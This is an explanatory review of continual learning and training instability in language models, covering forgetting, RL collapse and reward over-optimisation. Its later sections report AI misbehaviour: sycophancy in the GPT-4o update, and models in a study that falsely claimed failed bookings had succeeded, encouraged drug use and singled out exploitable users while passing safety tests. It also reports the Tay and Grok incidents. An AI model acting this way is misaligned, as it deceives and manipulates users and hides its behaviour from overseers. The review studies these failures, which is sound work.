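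For 70 billion parameters, the formula gives about 60 trillion tokens, nearly twice what the largest DeepSeek-V4 model trained on. But 70 billion parameters is more than 200 times the largest model size tested, so the estimate is little more than a guess. If it is roughly right, current large models may finish pretraining before the problem starts, but a model that trained indefinitely would eventually reach it. The effect was small enough that differences between the languages often hid it.

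When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, the models still got slower at learning Vietnamese, so switching languages was not the cause. The mixture may have slowed the decline. In the 27-million-parameter model, the decline cancelled out the early gains after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated.

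### Remedies in language models

Replay is the usual defence against forgetting. *MSSR* (2026) calls it particularly practical because it only changes the training data, whereas some other methods must estimate the importance of each of billions of weights. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that approximate replay, which uses similar text in place of the original data, cut forgetting to about a third in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Adding a penalty that kept the models' predictions close to their old ones cut forgetting to less than a seventh, and the models learned the new task just as well.

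The replayed text does not have to come from people. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on the open model Nemotron 3 Super. Its developers mixed the original fine-tuning data with text that the unmodified Nemotron model had generated.

Other methods limit which weights can change. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank correction to them. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 trivia facts one after another, without replay. The model's score on a separate set of questions fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA.

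Lin and colleagues did much better with a memory layer, which replaces one feed-forward network with a million small slots and uses only a few for each token. They updated the 500 slots that a new fact used heavily but ordinary text seldom used, and the score fell by only 11%. Updating every slot that the new text used still caused a lot of forgetting. Their model had its memory layer from pretraining onwards, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and also reports minimal forgetting.

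Developers can also store new information outside the weights. *DYNA* (2026) puts it in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and leaves the model frozen. This prevents the model from forgetting what it has already learned, but its weights don't learn anything new, so the method seems better suited to adding facts than skills.

There is less evidence on restoring plasticity in language models. In the continued-pretraining tests in *FIRE* (2026), resetting the whole network worked poorly because the model lost too much of what it knew. A partial reset did better. Preventing the loss of plasticity may be easier. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) pretrained billion-parameter models with three strengths of weight decay and three learning rates, then fine-tuned each on six reasoning datasets. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay gave better results after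 fine-tuning. The model with the lowest pretraining loss was not always the best after fine-tuning, so a developer who looks only at pretraining loss could easily choose the wrong setting.

### Do any deployed models keep learning?

Lin and colleagues describe modern language models as "typically static after deployment," and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have said publicly that their main models update their weights continuously. The closest known case is Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor trains it on users' interactions, producing a new version about every five hours. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a deeplearning.ai article, Composer 2.5 rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding. Whether Composer counts as a frontier model depends on how much weight one gives to coding alone.

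Composer shows that frequent updates to a strong model are feasible, but it provides little evidence about what happens over years. Cursor can start again from a new base model whenever it releases a new generation, which would reset any slow decline.

Some experiments that look like continual learning start over each time. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that edited its own weights and raised its score on mathematics problems by up to 6.6 percentage points. Each session started from the original weights, so neither gains nor damage could accumulate across sessions.

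### Is periodic retraining enough?

Developers retrain large models every so often on a mixture of old and new data. If they train a new network from scratch each time, they largely avoid these problems. The mixture prevents forgetting, as in the two-weight example, and a new network has not had time to lose its plasticity. Overtraining can still occur if a single run is long enough relative to the size of the model.

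If developers keep a network's old weights, mixing old data with new protects what it has learned but does not necessarily preserve its ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues tested this with an image classifier that started with five classes and received five more at a time, up to 100. At every stage it trained on all the classes so far, which removed the usual cause of forgetting. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Continual backpropagation removed the gap.

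Retraining a large language model from scratch also costs millions of dollars each time, according to Dohare and colleagues, which makes it too expensive a way to learn from the previous day's conversations. Replay takes more resources over time too, because the store of old material grows with everything the model learns.

In some industries, keeping the old data is impractical. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied maintenance data from Bosch covering 25 product configurations over five years. The machines produced so much sensor data that storing it all and retraining repeatedly was often infeasible, but the model still had to work for older configurations, which stayed in production. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

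## Why does reinforcement learning on language models collapse?

During reinforcement learning, language models train on answers they have just written, much as the simulated robot that ended up unable to walk learned from its own movements. Their training can also collapse, with the reward climbing for a while and then dropping sharply along with test scores. Most of the research concerns two causes. The model's answers can lose their variety, and the program that generates the answers can assign them different probabilities than the program that trains on them.

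### The loop

For each question in the training set, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, an answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average reward, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of tokens in the right answers and lowers that of tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. The loop then repeats with the new weights.

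This loop is less stable than pretraining, where a bad update doesn't affect the next batch of text, so that batch can correct it. In reinforcement learning, a bad update changes the answers that the model learns from next. If those answers get worse, there are fewer good ones to reinforce. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that group.

Faults in the surrounding software can also disrupt training. If a sandbox crashes and the software records a reward of zero, the update penalizes an attempt that may have been fine. *K2-Horizon* discards the whole group of attempts whenever one fails for technical reasons. Discarding only the failed attempt would bias the group's average, because long attempts with many tool calls are more likely to crash.

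Generating answers is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch of them. After the first update, the model being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the answers. GRPO measures this difference with a ratio for each token, the new probability divided by the old one. It then clips the ratio, so once a token in a good answer has become, say, 20% more likely than it was, the batch stops increasing its probability. A similar limit applies to decreasing the probability of tokens in bad answers.

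### How answers lose their variety

Reinforcement can narrow a model's answers even when several are equally good. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C, and the model initially gives them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A and B earn the same reward, so they have the same advantage. But the model writes A twice as often, so A gets twice as much reinforcement. Many such small updates have the following effect:

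| Correct answer A | Correct answer B | Wrong answer C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 67% | 28% | 5% | 0.78 |
| 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.55 |

The model has almost stopped making the mistake, as intended, but its probability of giving B has also fallen by a third, even though B was correct every time.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trace the fall in entropy to this pattern. For a small update that changes the logits by $\Delta z$, the change in entropy is approximately

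$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}(\ln p,\ \Delta z)$$

If the update mainly makes likely answers more likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls, but entropy rises if the update makes a rare answer more likely. A model that is right only 10% of the time would therefore give more varied answers at first as it improves. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, and that entropy fell sharply early in every run without intervention.

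They also fitted a curve relating entropy $H$ to the model's score $R$ on later tests:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. When entropy reaches zero, $e^H$ is 1 and the score is $b-a$. On this curve the model cannot score any higher, however long it trains. Most of the gain also comes early. If a run starts at an entropy of 1, it has made 62% of its possible gain by the time entropy has halved.

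The curve describes runs without intervention and is probably not a hard limit. Cui and colleagues' remedies kept entropy much higher and still produced better scores. With the same constants, higher entropy would have meant lower scores.

### Keeping the variety

The simplest remedy is to change the clipping limits. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before clipping stops the increase, but a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. To give rare tokens more room to grow, developers can raise the upper limit, often to 28%, without changing the lower one. This fits the finding in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) that clipping at the lower limit raises entropy while clipping at the upper limit reduces it.

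Cui and colleagues instead target the tokens with the highest covariance, which lower entropy the most. Their Clip-Cov method limits the updates from these tokens, and their KL-Cov method penalises changes in the model's probabilities at those positions. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation page for their code, gives average scores on seven mathematics tests for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

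| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Raising the upper limit barely helped the smaller model. The averages don't show that the higher limit raised the larger model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, from 21.8 to 35.6, but lowered its score on MATH-500, an easier test, from 84.2 to 77.2. The covariance methods look better, especially at 32 billion parameters, but verl reports no repeated runs, so the differences of about two points at 7 billion could be partly due to chance.

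Another option is an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping probability spread out. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage. The K2 Team used a bonus for the web search and knowledge work models, two of the flagship's five specialist models.

The team dealt with an actual entropy collapse in its 0.9B model by changing the training tasks. When it applied its recipe for reinforcement learning on mathematics to a later mid-training checkpoint, both entropy and performance fell. It then trained on mathematics, coding, mathematics and coding, in that order, and mathematics scores started to improve again after the coding stage. A plausible explanation is that coding rewarded different patterns and weakened the ones that training on mathematics had reinforced. But *K2-Horizon* gives no entropy figures for this case and does not compare coding with other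 tasks, so any change of task might have worked.

The 3.7B and 7B models narrowed in a different way. After long training on tasks with many steps, they tended to get stuck in loops when writing long answers. The K2 Team collected examples of the models' own loops and briefly trained the models to prefer alternatives. This almost entirely removed the runaway answers and left standard benchmark scores about the same.

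### When narrowing does no harm

Low entropy is sometimes desirable, since most mathematics problems have one right answer and a good model should be confident of it. The K2 Team's knowledge-work specialist shows how a model can gain from concentrating its answers. The team gave it 32 attempts at each task and measured how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of the 32 did.

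| | Early in training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt succeeds | 73.3% | 89.3% |
| At least one of 32 attempts succeeds | 90.7% | 98.1% |

Much of the improvement came from the model more reliably solving tasks it could already solve sometimes. The second row also rose because the model began to solve tasks it had previously failed in all 32 attempts, so narrowing had not yet removed its ability to find new solutions. However, the specialist was trained with an entropy bonus, so the result may not apply to a run in which entropy falls unchecked.

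Where a model loses variety may matter more than how much it loses. *Reasoning with Exploration* finds that entropy is higher at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and that models tend to check and correct themselves when entropy is high. Being certain about the second half of a word probably does little harm, but a model that is certain about what follows every "however" has fewer ways to recover from a mistake.

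Entropy collapse may also make a model overconfident. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with more severe entropy collapse are less well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy less closely. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a model could keep its test scores and still become less trustworthy.

### Two programs, one set of weights

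Developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, because each is fast at its own job. Both use the same weights, so in exact arithmetic they would compute the same probability for each token. But they add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In BF16, the 16-bit format that makes late loss spikes more likely, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258.

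The model then learns from answers drawn from slightly wrong probabilities. Weighting each answer by an importance ratio can correct for this. The ratio is the answer's probability under the training program divided by its probability under the generating program. Suppose the generating program gives answers A and B a 50% chance each, the training program gives them 40% and 60%, and A earns a reward of 1 while B earns 0. The average reward under the training program's probabilities is 0.4, but the generated answers average 0.5. Weighting A by 0.8 and B by 1.2 brings the average back to 0.4.

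The ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios of all its tokens, so tiny errors can compound in a long answer. If every token had a ratio of 1.001, an answer of 10,000 tokens would have a ratio of about 22,000. This is a worst case, because real errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If each token's ratio were randomly 0.1% too high or too low, the answer's ratio would usually stay within 10% or 20% of 1. The danger comes from errors that are larger or mostly go in the same direction.

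Developers can correct for the mismatch with a separate ratio for each token or a single ratio for the whole answer. The per-token ratios stay close to 1 but do not fully correct the gradient. The single ratio fully corrects the gradient, but it varies so much that a few answers can dominate an update, which slows learning. With either method, developers usually cap extreme ratios or drop the answers that have them.

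### Is rounding the root of the problem?

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that developers should remove the mismatch by switching from BF16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 gives three more of them to precision and covers a smaller range. The next number above 1 is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.008 in BF16. BF16's wider range is useful in pretraining, but Qi and colleagues argue that a pretrained model no longer needs it. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model write answers with one program, then recomputed the probabilities with another. The mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

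They then designed a test that any sound method should pass. They gave the model 40 attempts at each problem in a mathematics collection and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. The model could already solve each of these some of the time, so training should bring its accuracy close to 100%. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a different training framework.

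| Format and method | Best training accuracy | Collapsed? |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO without correction | 73% and 84% | yes |
| BF16, GRPO with capped token ratios | 82% and 88% | yes |
| BF16, GRPO with whole-answer ratios, extreme answers dropped | 95% | no |
| FP16, basic method with whole-answer ratios | 99% | no |

The choice of method hardly mattered in FP16. Training in BF16 also became stable when the generating program used 32-bit numbers, but generation then took nearly three times as long. This is good evidence that rounding helped cause these collapses, because only the precision changed while the weights, problems and training method stayed the same. FP16 runs also learned faster or more stably than BF16 runs in a 14-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model.

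In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree that precision is the root cause. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, accuracy collapsed around step 300, and a run in FP16 collapsed similarly. The mismatch grew during training, along with the size of the gradient, and a learning rate ten times lower suppressed it. Rounding alone would not obviously explain why the mismatch depends on the learning rate. They suspect that training moves the weights into regions of higher curvature, where the same rounding errors have larger effects, but they did not measure the curvature.

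Longer answers seem to contribute to collapse. Around step 100, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the error in the gradient grows at most with the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises the upper limit on the error ninefold. They use the jump in length as a warning sign and start halving the learning rate some time afterwards. This stabilised both the BF16 and FP16 runs.

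In the 4-billion-parameter model, the jump came near step 110. Halving the learning rate every 125 or 204 steps worked, but halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. The recommended interval is 1.8 times the step at which the jump occurs, but this figure rests on two models of similar design and may not hold for others. A lower learning rate also makes every update smaller, so its success does not show that the mismatch caused the collapse.

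The two studies may be compatible. Both link collapse to a growing mismatch, although Qi and colleagues saw it grow before the collapse, while Zhang, Li and colleagues saw it begin at about the same step. Rounding may cause the initial error, and the course of training may determine how much it grows. If so, FP16 would delay collapse without guaranteeing stability. The experiments also differed in ways that could affect the outcome. Capping token ratios failed for Qi and colleagues, who made four updates from each batch, but prevented collapse for Zhang, Li and colleagues, who made one.

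Human data had little to do with these failures. The models wrote the answers, and the reward depended on whether an answer was correct, not on human ratings. People may have written many of the problems, but Zhang, Li and colleagues found that models trained on only a quarter of the problems collapsed no sooner and, if anything, slightly later.

### One ratio for the whole answer

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, blame collapse on GRPO's use of a separate ratio for each token. This ratio compares the token's probability under the new and old weights, so it matters even if the two programs agree perfectly. Reweighting works on average over many samples, but GRPO has only one sampled token at each position. They argue that the ratios therefore add noise, which accumulates over long answers.

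Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer, averaged over its length:

$$s = \left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{answer})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{answer})}\right)^{1/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. An answer whose tokens all have a ratio of 1.001 gets $s = 1.001$, whatever its length. GSPO also clips much more tightly, to a range from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in their experiments, so it would clip that answer if its reward was above average. It clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO did and still learned more from the same amount of computing.

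Zheng and colleagues report that collapses under GRPO were often irreversible. Returning to an earlier checkpoint did not help, even with new settings or different questions, whereas it usually works in pretraining. The damage may already have been present in the checkpoints, but Zheng and colleagues do not say how far back they went or how many runs failed.

GSPO may work for a different reason from the one Zheng and colleagues give. Taking the $n$-th root makes the ratio manageable, but the result no longer corrects the average as an importance ratio should. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weighting but kept the clipping on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same family as the one they used. The model learned about equally well, so the benefit probably comes from the clipping, which ignores answers whose probability has changed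 too much.

Qi and colleagues found that GSPO stayed stable in BF16 for longer than GRPO with capped token ratios, but they still count it among the methods that eventually collapse.

### When the experts change

Mixture-of-experts models are especially difficult to train this way because the router either uses an expert or doesn't. If two experts score 0.301 and 0.300 for the last available place, an error of 0.002 can change which one is chosen. The token then passes through a different part of the network, and its probability may change sharply.

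Such a swap can happen in two ways. Rounding can make the generating and training programs choose different experts for the same token, which is one reason Qi and colleagues expect a larger mismatch in these models. An update to the weights can also change the choice. In the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the experts chosen for an answer were different after a single update. This figure compares the old and new weights, not the two programs. Some later work, such as *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, blurs this distinction by attributing the mismatch between programs to the shifts caused by updates.

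Before GSPO, the Qwen team used Routing Replay, a method that records the experts chosen by the old weights and reuses them to calculate probabilities under the new weights. This resembles DeepSeek's use of older weights for routing during pretraining. Without Routing Replay, GRPO did not converge properly on the mixture-of-experts model, which is fairly direct evidence that changing experts caused the failure. However, the method requires extra memory and communication, and it may limit what the model can learn. GSPO trained stably without it, perhaps because a few jumps have little effect on an average over thousands of tokens.

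The K2 Team trained its flagship model, also a mixture of experts, with capped token ratios, the correction that failed in Qi and colleagues' BF16 test. For some specialists, the team allowed answers generated by weights up to five updates old, and different versions of the model could generate different parts of one answer. Rewards for the three tool-using specialists rose or levelled off without collapsing. But the search specialist trained for only 40 steps and the tool-use specialist for 100, while Zhang, Li and colleagues' model collapsed at around 300. Batch sizes differed, so the step counts are not directly comparable, but longer runs might still have failed.

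### Are the best performers the most fragile?

Zhang, Yao and colleagues claimed in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (January 2026) that models with excellent final performance are often exceptionally fragile during training. To test fragility, they disturbed training runs partway through and checked whether the runs recovered. One disturbance multiplied the learning rate by ten for ten steps. Others added noise to the weights, corrupted some of the training text or flipped the sign of some gradients. This is better than collecting stories of failed runs, because the researchers know exactly what they changed and when.

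The clearest result comes from a simulated running robot trained with three algorithms that had performed about equally well. A brief jump in the learning rate permanently ruined training with PPO, while SAC and TD3 recovered. A method's stability therefore can't be judged from its performance, though this result doesn't show that better performers are more fragile.

The result fits the idea that learning from one's own recent behaviour is risky. PPO learns only from what the current version of the robot has just done, so a bad update immediately spoils the data it learns from next. SAC and TD3 also learn from up to a million stored earlier experiences, and a single bad update leaves most of them unchanged. Zhang, Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the algorithms differ in other ways. For example, SAC rewards variety much more strongly than PPO did in these experiments.

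The evidence on language models is weaker. The experiments covered only the pretraining of GPT-2 models with 124 million to 774 million parameters, and included no reinforcement learning on language models. The supplement reports that larger models were disproportionately fragile when the researchers disturbed the optimizer, but even the largest was tiny by current standards. For the claim about top language models, Zhang, Yao and colleagues rely on published accounts of loss spikes in GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA. Those accounts show that strong models had trouble in training, but weaker models have spikes too, and nobody disturbed both groups in the same way to see which recovered better.

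## What happens when a system learns from its users and raters?

Reward and test scores usually fall together when reinforcement learning collapses. But if the reward comes from people's judgements, or the training text comes from their posts, the model's behaviour can get worse while the run goes smoothly, and the first sign may be complaints from users.

People can affect a model through its training or through its context, the text it reads before it answers. If the developer trains on their ratings or writing, the weights change, and the model may behave differently with everyone. If their words only enter the context, the weights stay the same and the effect ends when that text is gone.

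### When a higher score means a worse answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores the system's answers, but it only approximates what people prefer. If developers optimise against it for long enough, the system learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so the scores keep rising while the real quality falls, a problem known as reward over-optimisation.

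Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of the results. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

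Their simplest method was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model's weights, but it does change which answers come out. The KL divergence measures the size of that change. It is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. For best-of-$n$ sampling it is

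$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 0 for a single answer and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the gold reward peaks at 2.5 when $d=5$ and is back to zero at $d=10$. These round numbers are only an illustration, because reaching $d=5$ would mean choosing the best of about 200 billion answers. With $\beta=0.2$, the peak is half as high and comes at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 answers.

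Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. That makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. For reinforcement learning, which does change the weights, a slightly different formula fitted better:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Part of the problem is that choosing the answer with the highest score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose the score is the true quality plus a random error, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average. But this can't explain why quality falls, because a higher score would still mean a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must behave differently from this simple model or that some other effect also contributes.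 Length is a plausible example. Longer answers may often be better, but a model that keeps adding words will eventually produce padding.

The experiment also suggests that over-optimisation can occur without inconsistent human ratings. The gold model had learned from people, but in this experiment its scores defined what counted as good, and the higher-scoring answer was always the preferred one. Over-optimisation still occurred because the smaller models were imperfect copies of the gold model.

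### What later work changed

Some newer methods train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, but they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged the answers. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

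Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons made reward models more robust, but they had no clear formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, the best possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With few comparisons, letting the model move farther from its starting point brings no gain and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, extra data also helps surprisingly little. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 40%, and each tenfold increase in data justifies raising $K$ by about 2.3.

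To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion on its preferences. The peak gain followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest model. The trend held even when they added enough noise to change about a third of the preference labels, which suggests that noisy ratings alone needn't ruin a reward model. However, they did not use human ratings or run reinforcement learning, only best-of-$n$ sampling and a calculation that imitates it.

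These problems do not show that human feedback usually makes models worse. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality rose before it fell, and a developer who stops near the peak keeps most of the gain. They list summarising, answering questions and general assistance among the tasks for which developers had already used reward models successfully. Cursor's coding agent has also stayed competitive while learning from its users.

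### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update changed the model's weights through new reinforcement learning.

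One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI combines several rewards, so adding one reduces the influence of the others. For example, an honest answer might score 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63, but if they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI did not give the real proportions, but it believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

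Before release, the model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial could hardly have settled whether the model was sycophantic, since it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model that flatters will do well in both training and the trial.

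OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback probably contributed to the failure, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it was the main cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no test of the update without the user ratings. It also says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

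### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when user ratings are the main reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to behave safely, and in each round updated its weights using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations. Other language models simulated the users.

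In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drug use and rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. The model began to do so within a few rounds of training.

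Most real users wouldn't reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users exploitable. Even when these were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and treat them differently. If 98 users give a sensible answer a reward of 1 and a harmful answer 0, while two users do the opposite, a model that always answers sensibly gets an average reward of 0.98. A model that gives harmful answers only to those two users gets 1, so training still favours manipulation, though by a small margin.

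The model could tell the users apart only if the conversation contained some clue. The exploitable users had background details implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, though the effect also appeared with other clues. Paid raters are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about them.

A model that had learned to exploit the 2% scored about the same as the original on the usual safety tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding general safety data to the training improved the models' test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

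Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began discouraging users from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to detect.

The study's main weakness is that its users were artificial, and some of them rewarded bad advice in ways that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real raters on factual and coding questions, though the stakes there were lower. Still, the results with artificial users show that this failure doesn't depend on humans. It can happen whenever the source of the reward can be manipulated and the model can detect whom it can manipulate.

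### Tay and Grok

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and two messaging apps. Within a day it was posting praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists. CNN (2016) reported that users could make it repeat anything by telling it to "repeat after me", and that others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack and took Tay offline.

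It is unclear how much Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users, though people often cite it as a model that learned to be hateful from them. CNN describes the bot as picking up new language from conversations, which might mean its weights changed, but repeating a sentence on command requires no learning. The Next Web (2016) noted that Microsoft blamed a specific vulnerability without explaining it. The company had tested Tay with filters and a small group of users, so the failure came from hostile users the tests had not prepared it for.

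In July 2025, Grok, the xAI chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, posted antisemitic and violent messages, including praise of Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that a software update on July 7 accidentally brought back old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. JNS reports that, according to xAI, the update made Grok mirror and amplify extremist posts, and the underlying model was not the cause.

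If xAI is right, only the context changed, because the old instructions and the users' posts were both text that Grok processed before replying. xAI could remove the instructions without retraining the model. But xAI had an interest in blaming a software error, and Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that it made another change to the instructions at about the same time. Over the July 4 weekend, it told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek concludes that Grok's training and the material it gathers probably contributed too. That is compatible with xAI's account, since the instructions may have triggered the messages while earlier training determined how Grok responded to those instructions.

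### Training on poor material

A model can also pick up bad behaviour from its training text, even if no user rewards it. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, which Betley and colleagues (2025) called "emergent misalignment". Williams and colleagues similarly found that harmful behaviour learned in one of their settings often appeared in others.

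Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether ordinary social media posts can do lasting damage to language models. They trained four existing models on posts from Twitter (now X). The "junk" posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none of these. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens, and the models went through it three times. All the models, including the originals used for comparison, then received the same short round of instruction tuning.

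The table shows scores out of 100 on school science questions, with the model prompted to reason step by step, and on finding information in long texts.

| Model | Science: original | Science: control | Science: junk | Long texts: original | Long texts: control | Long texts: junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
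| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.3 |

All four models did worse after the junk posts than after the control posts, so the effect is probably real. But the headline figures come from Llama 3 8B, which was unusually sensitive. Qwen3 4B, the newest of the four, lost about 4 points on science and less than 1 on long texts.

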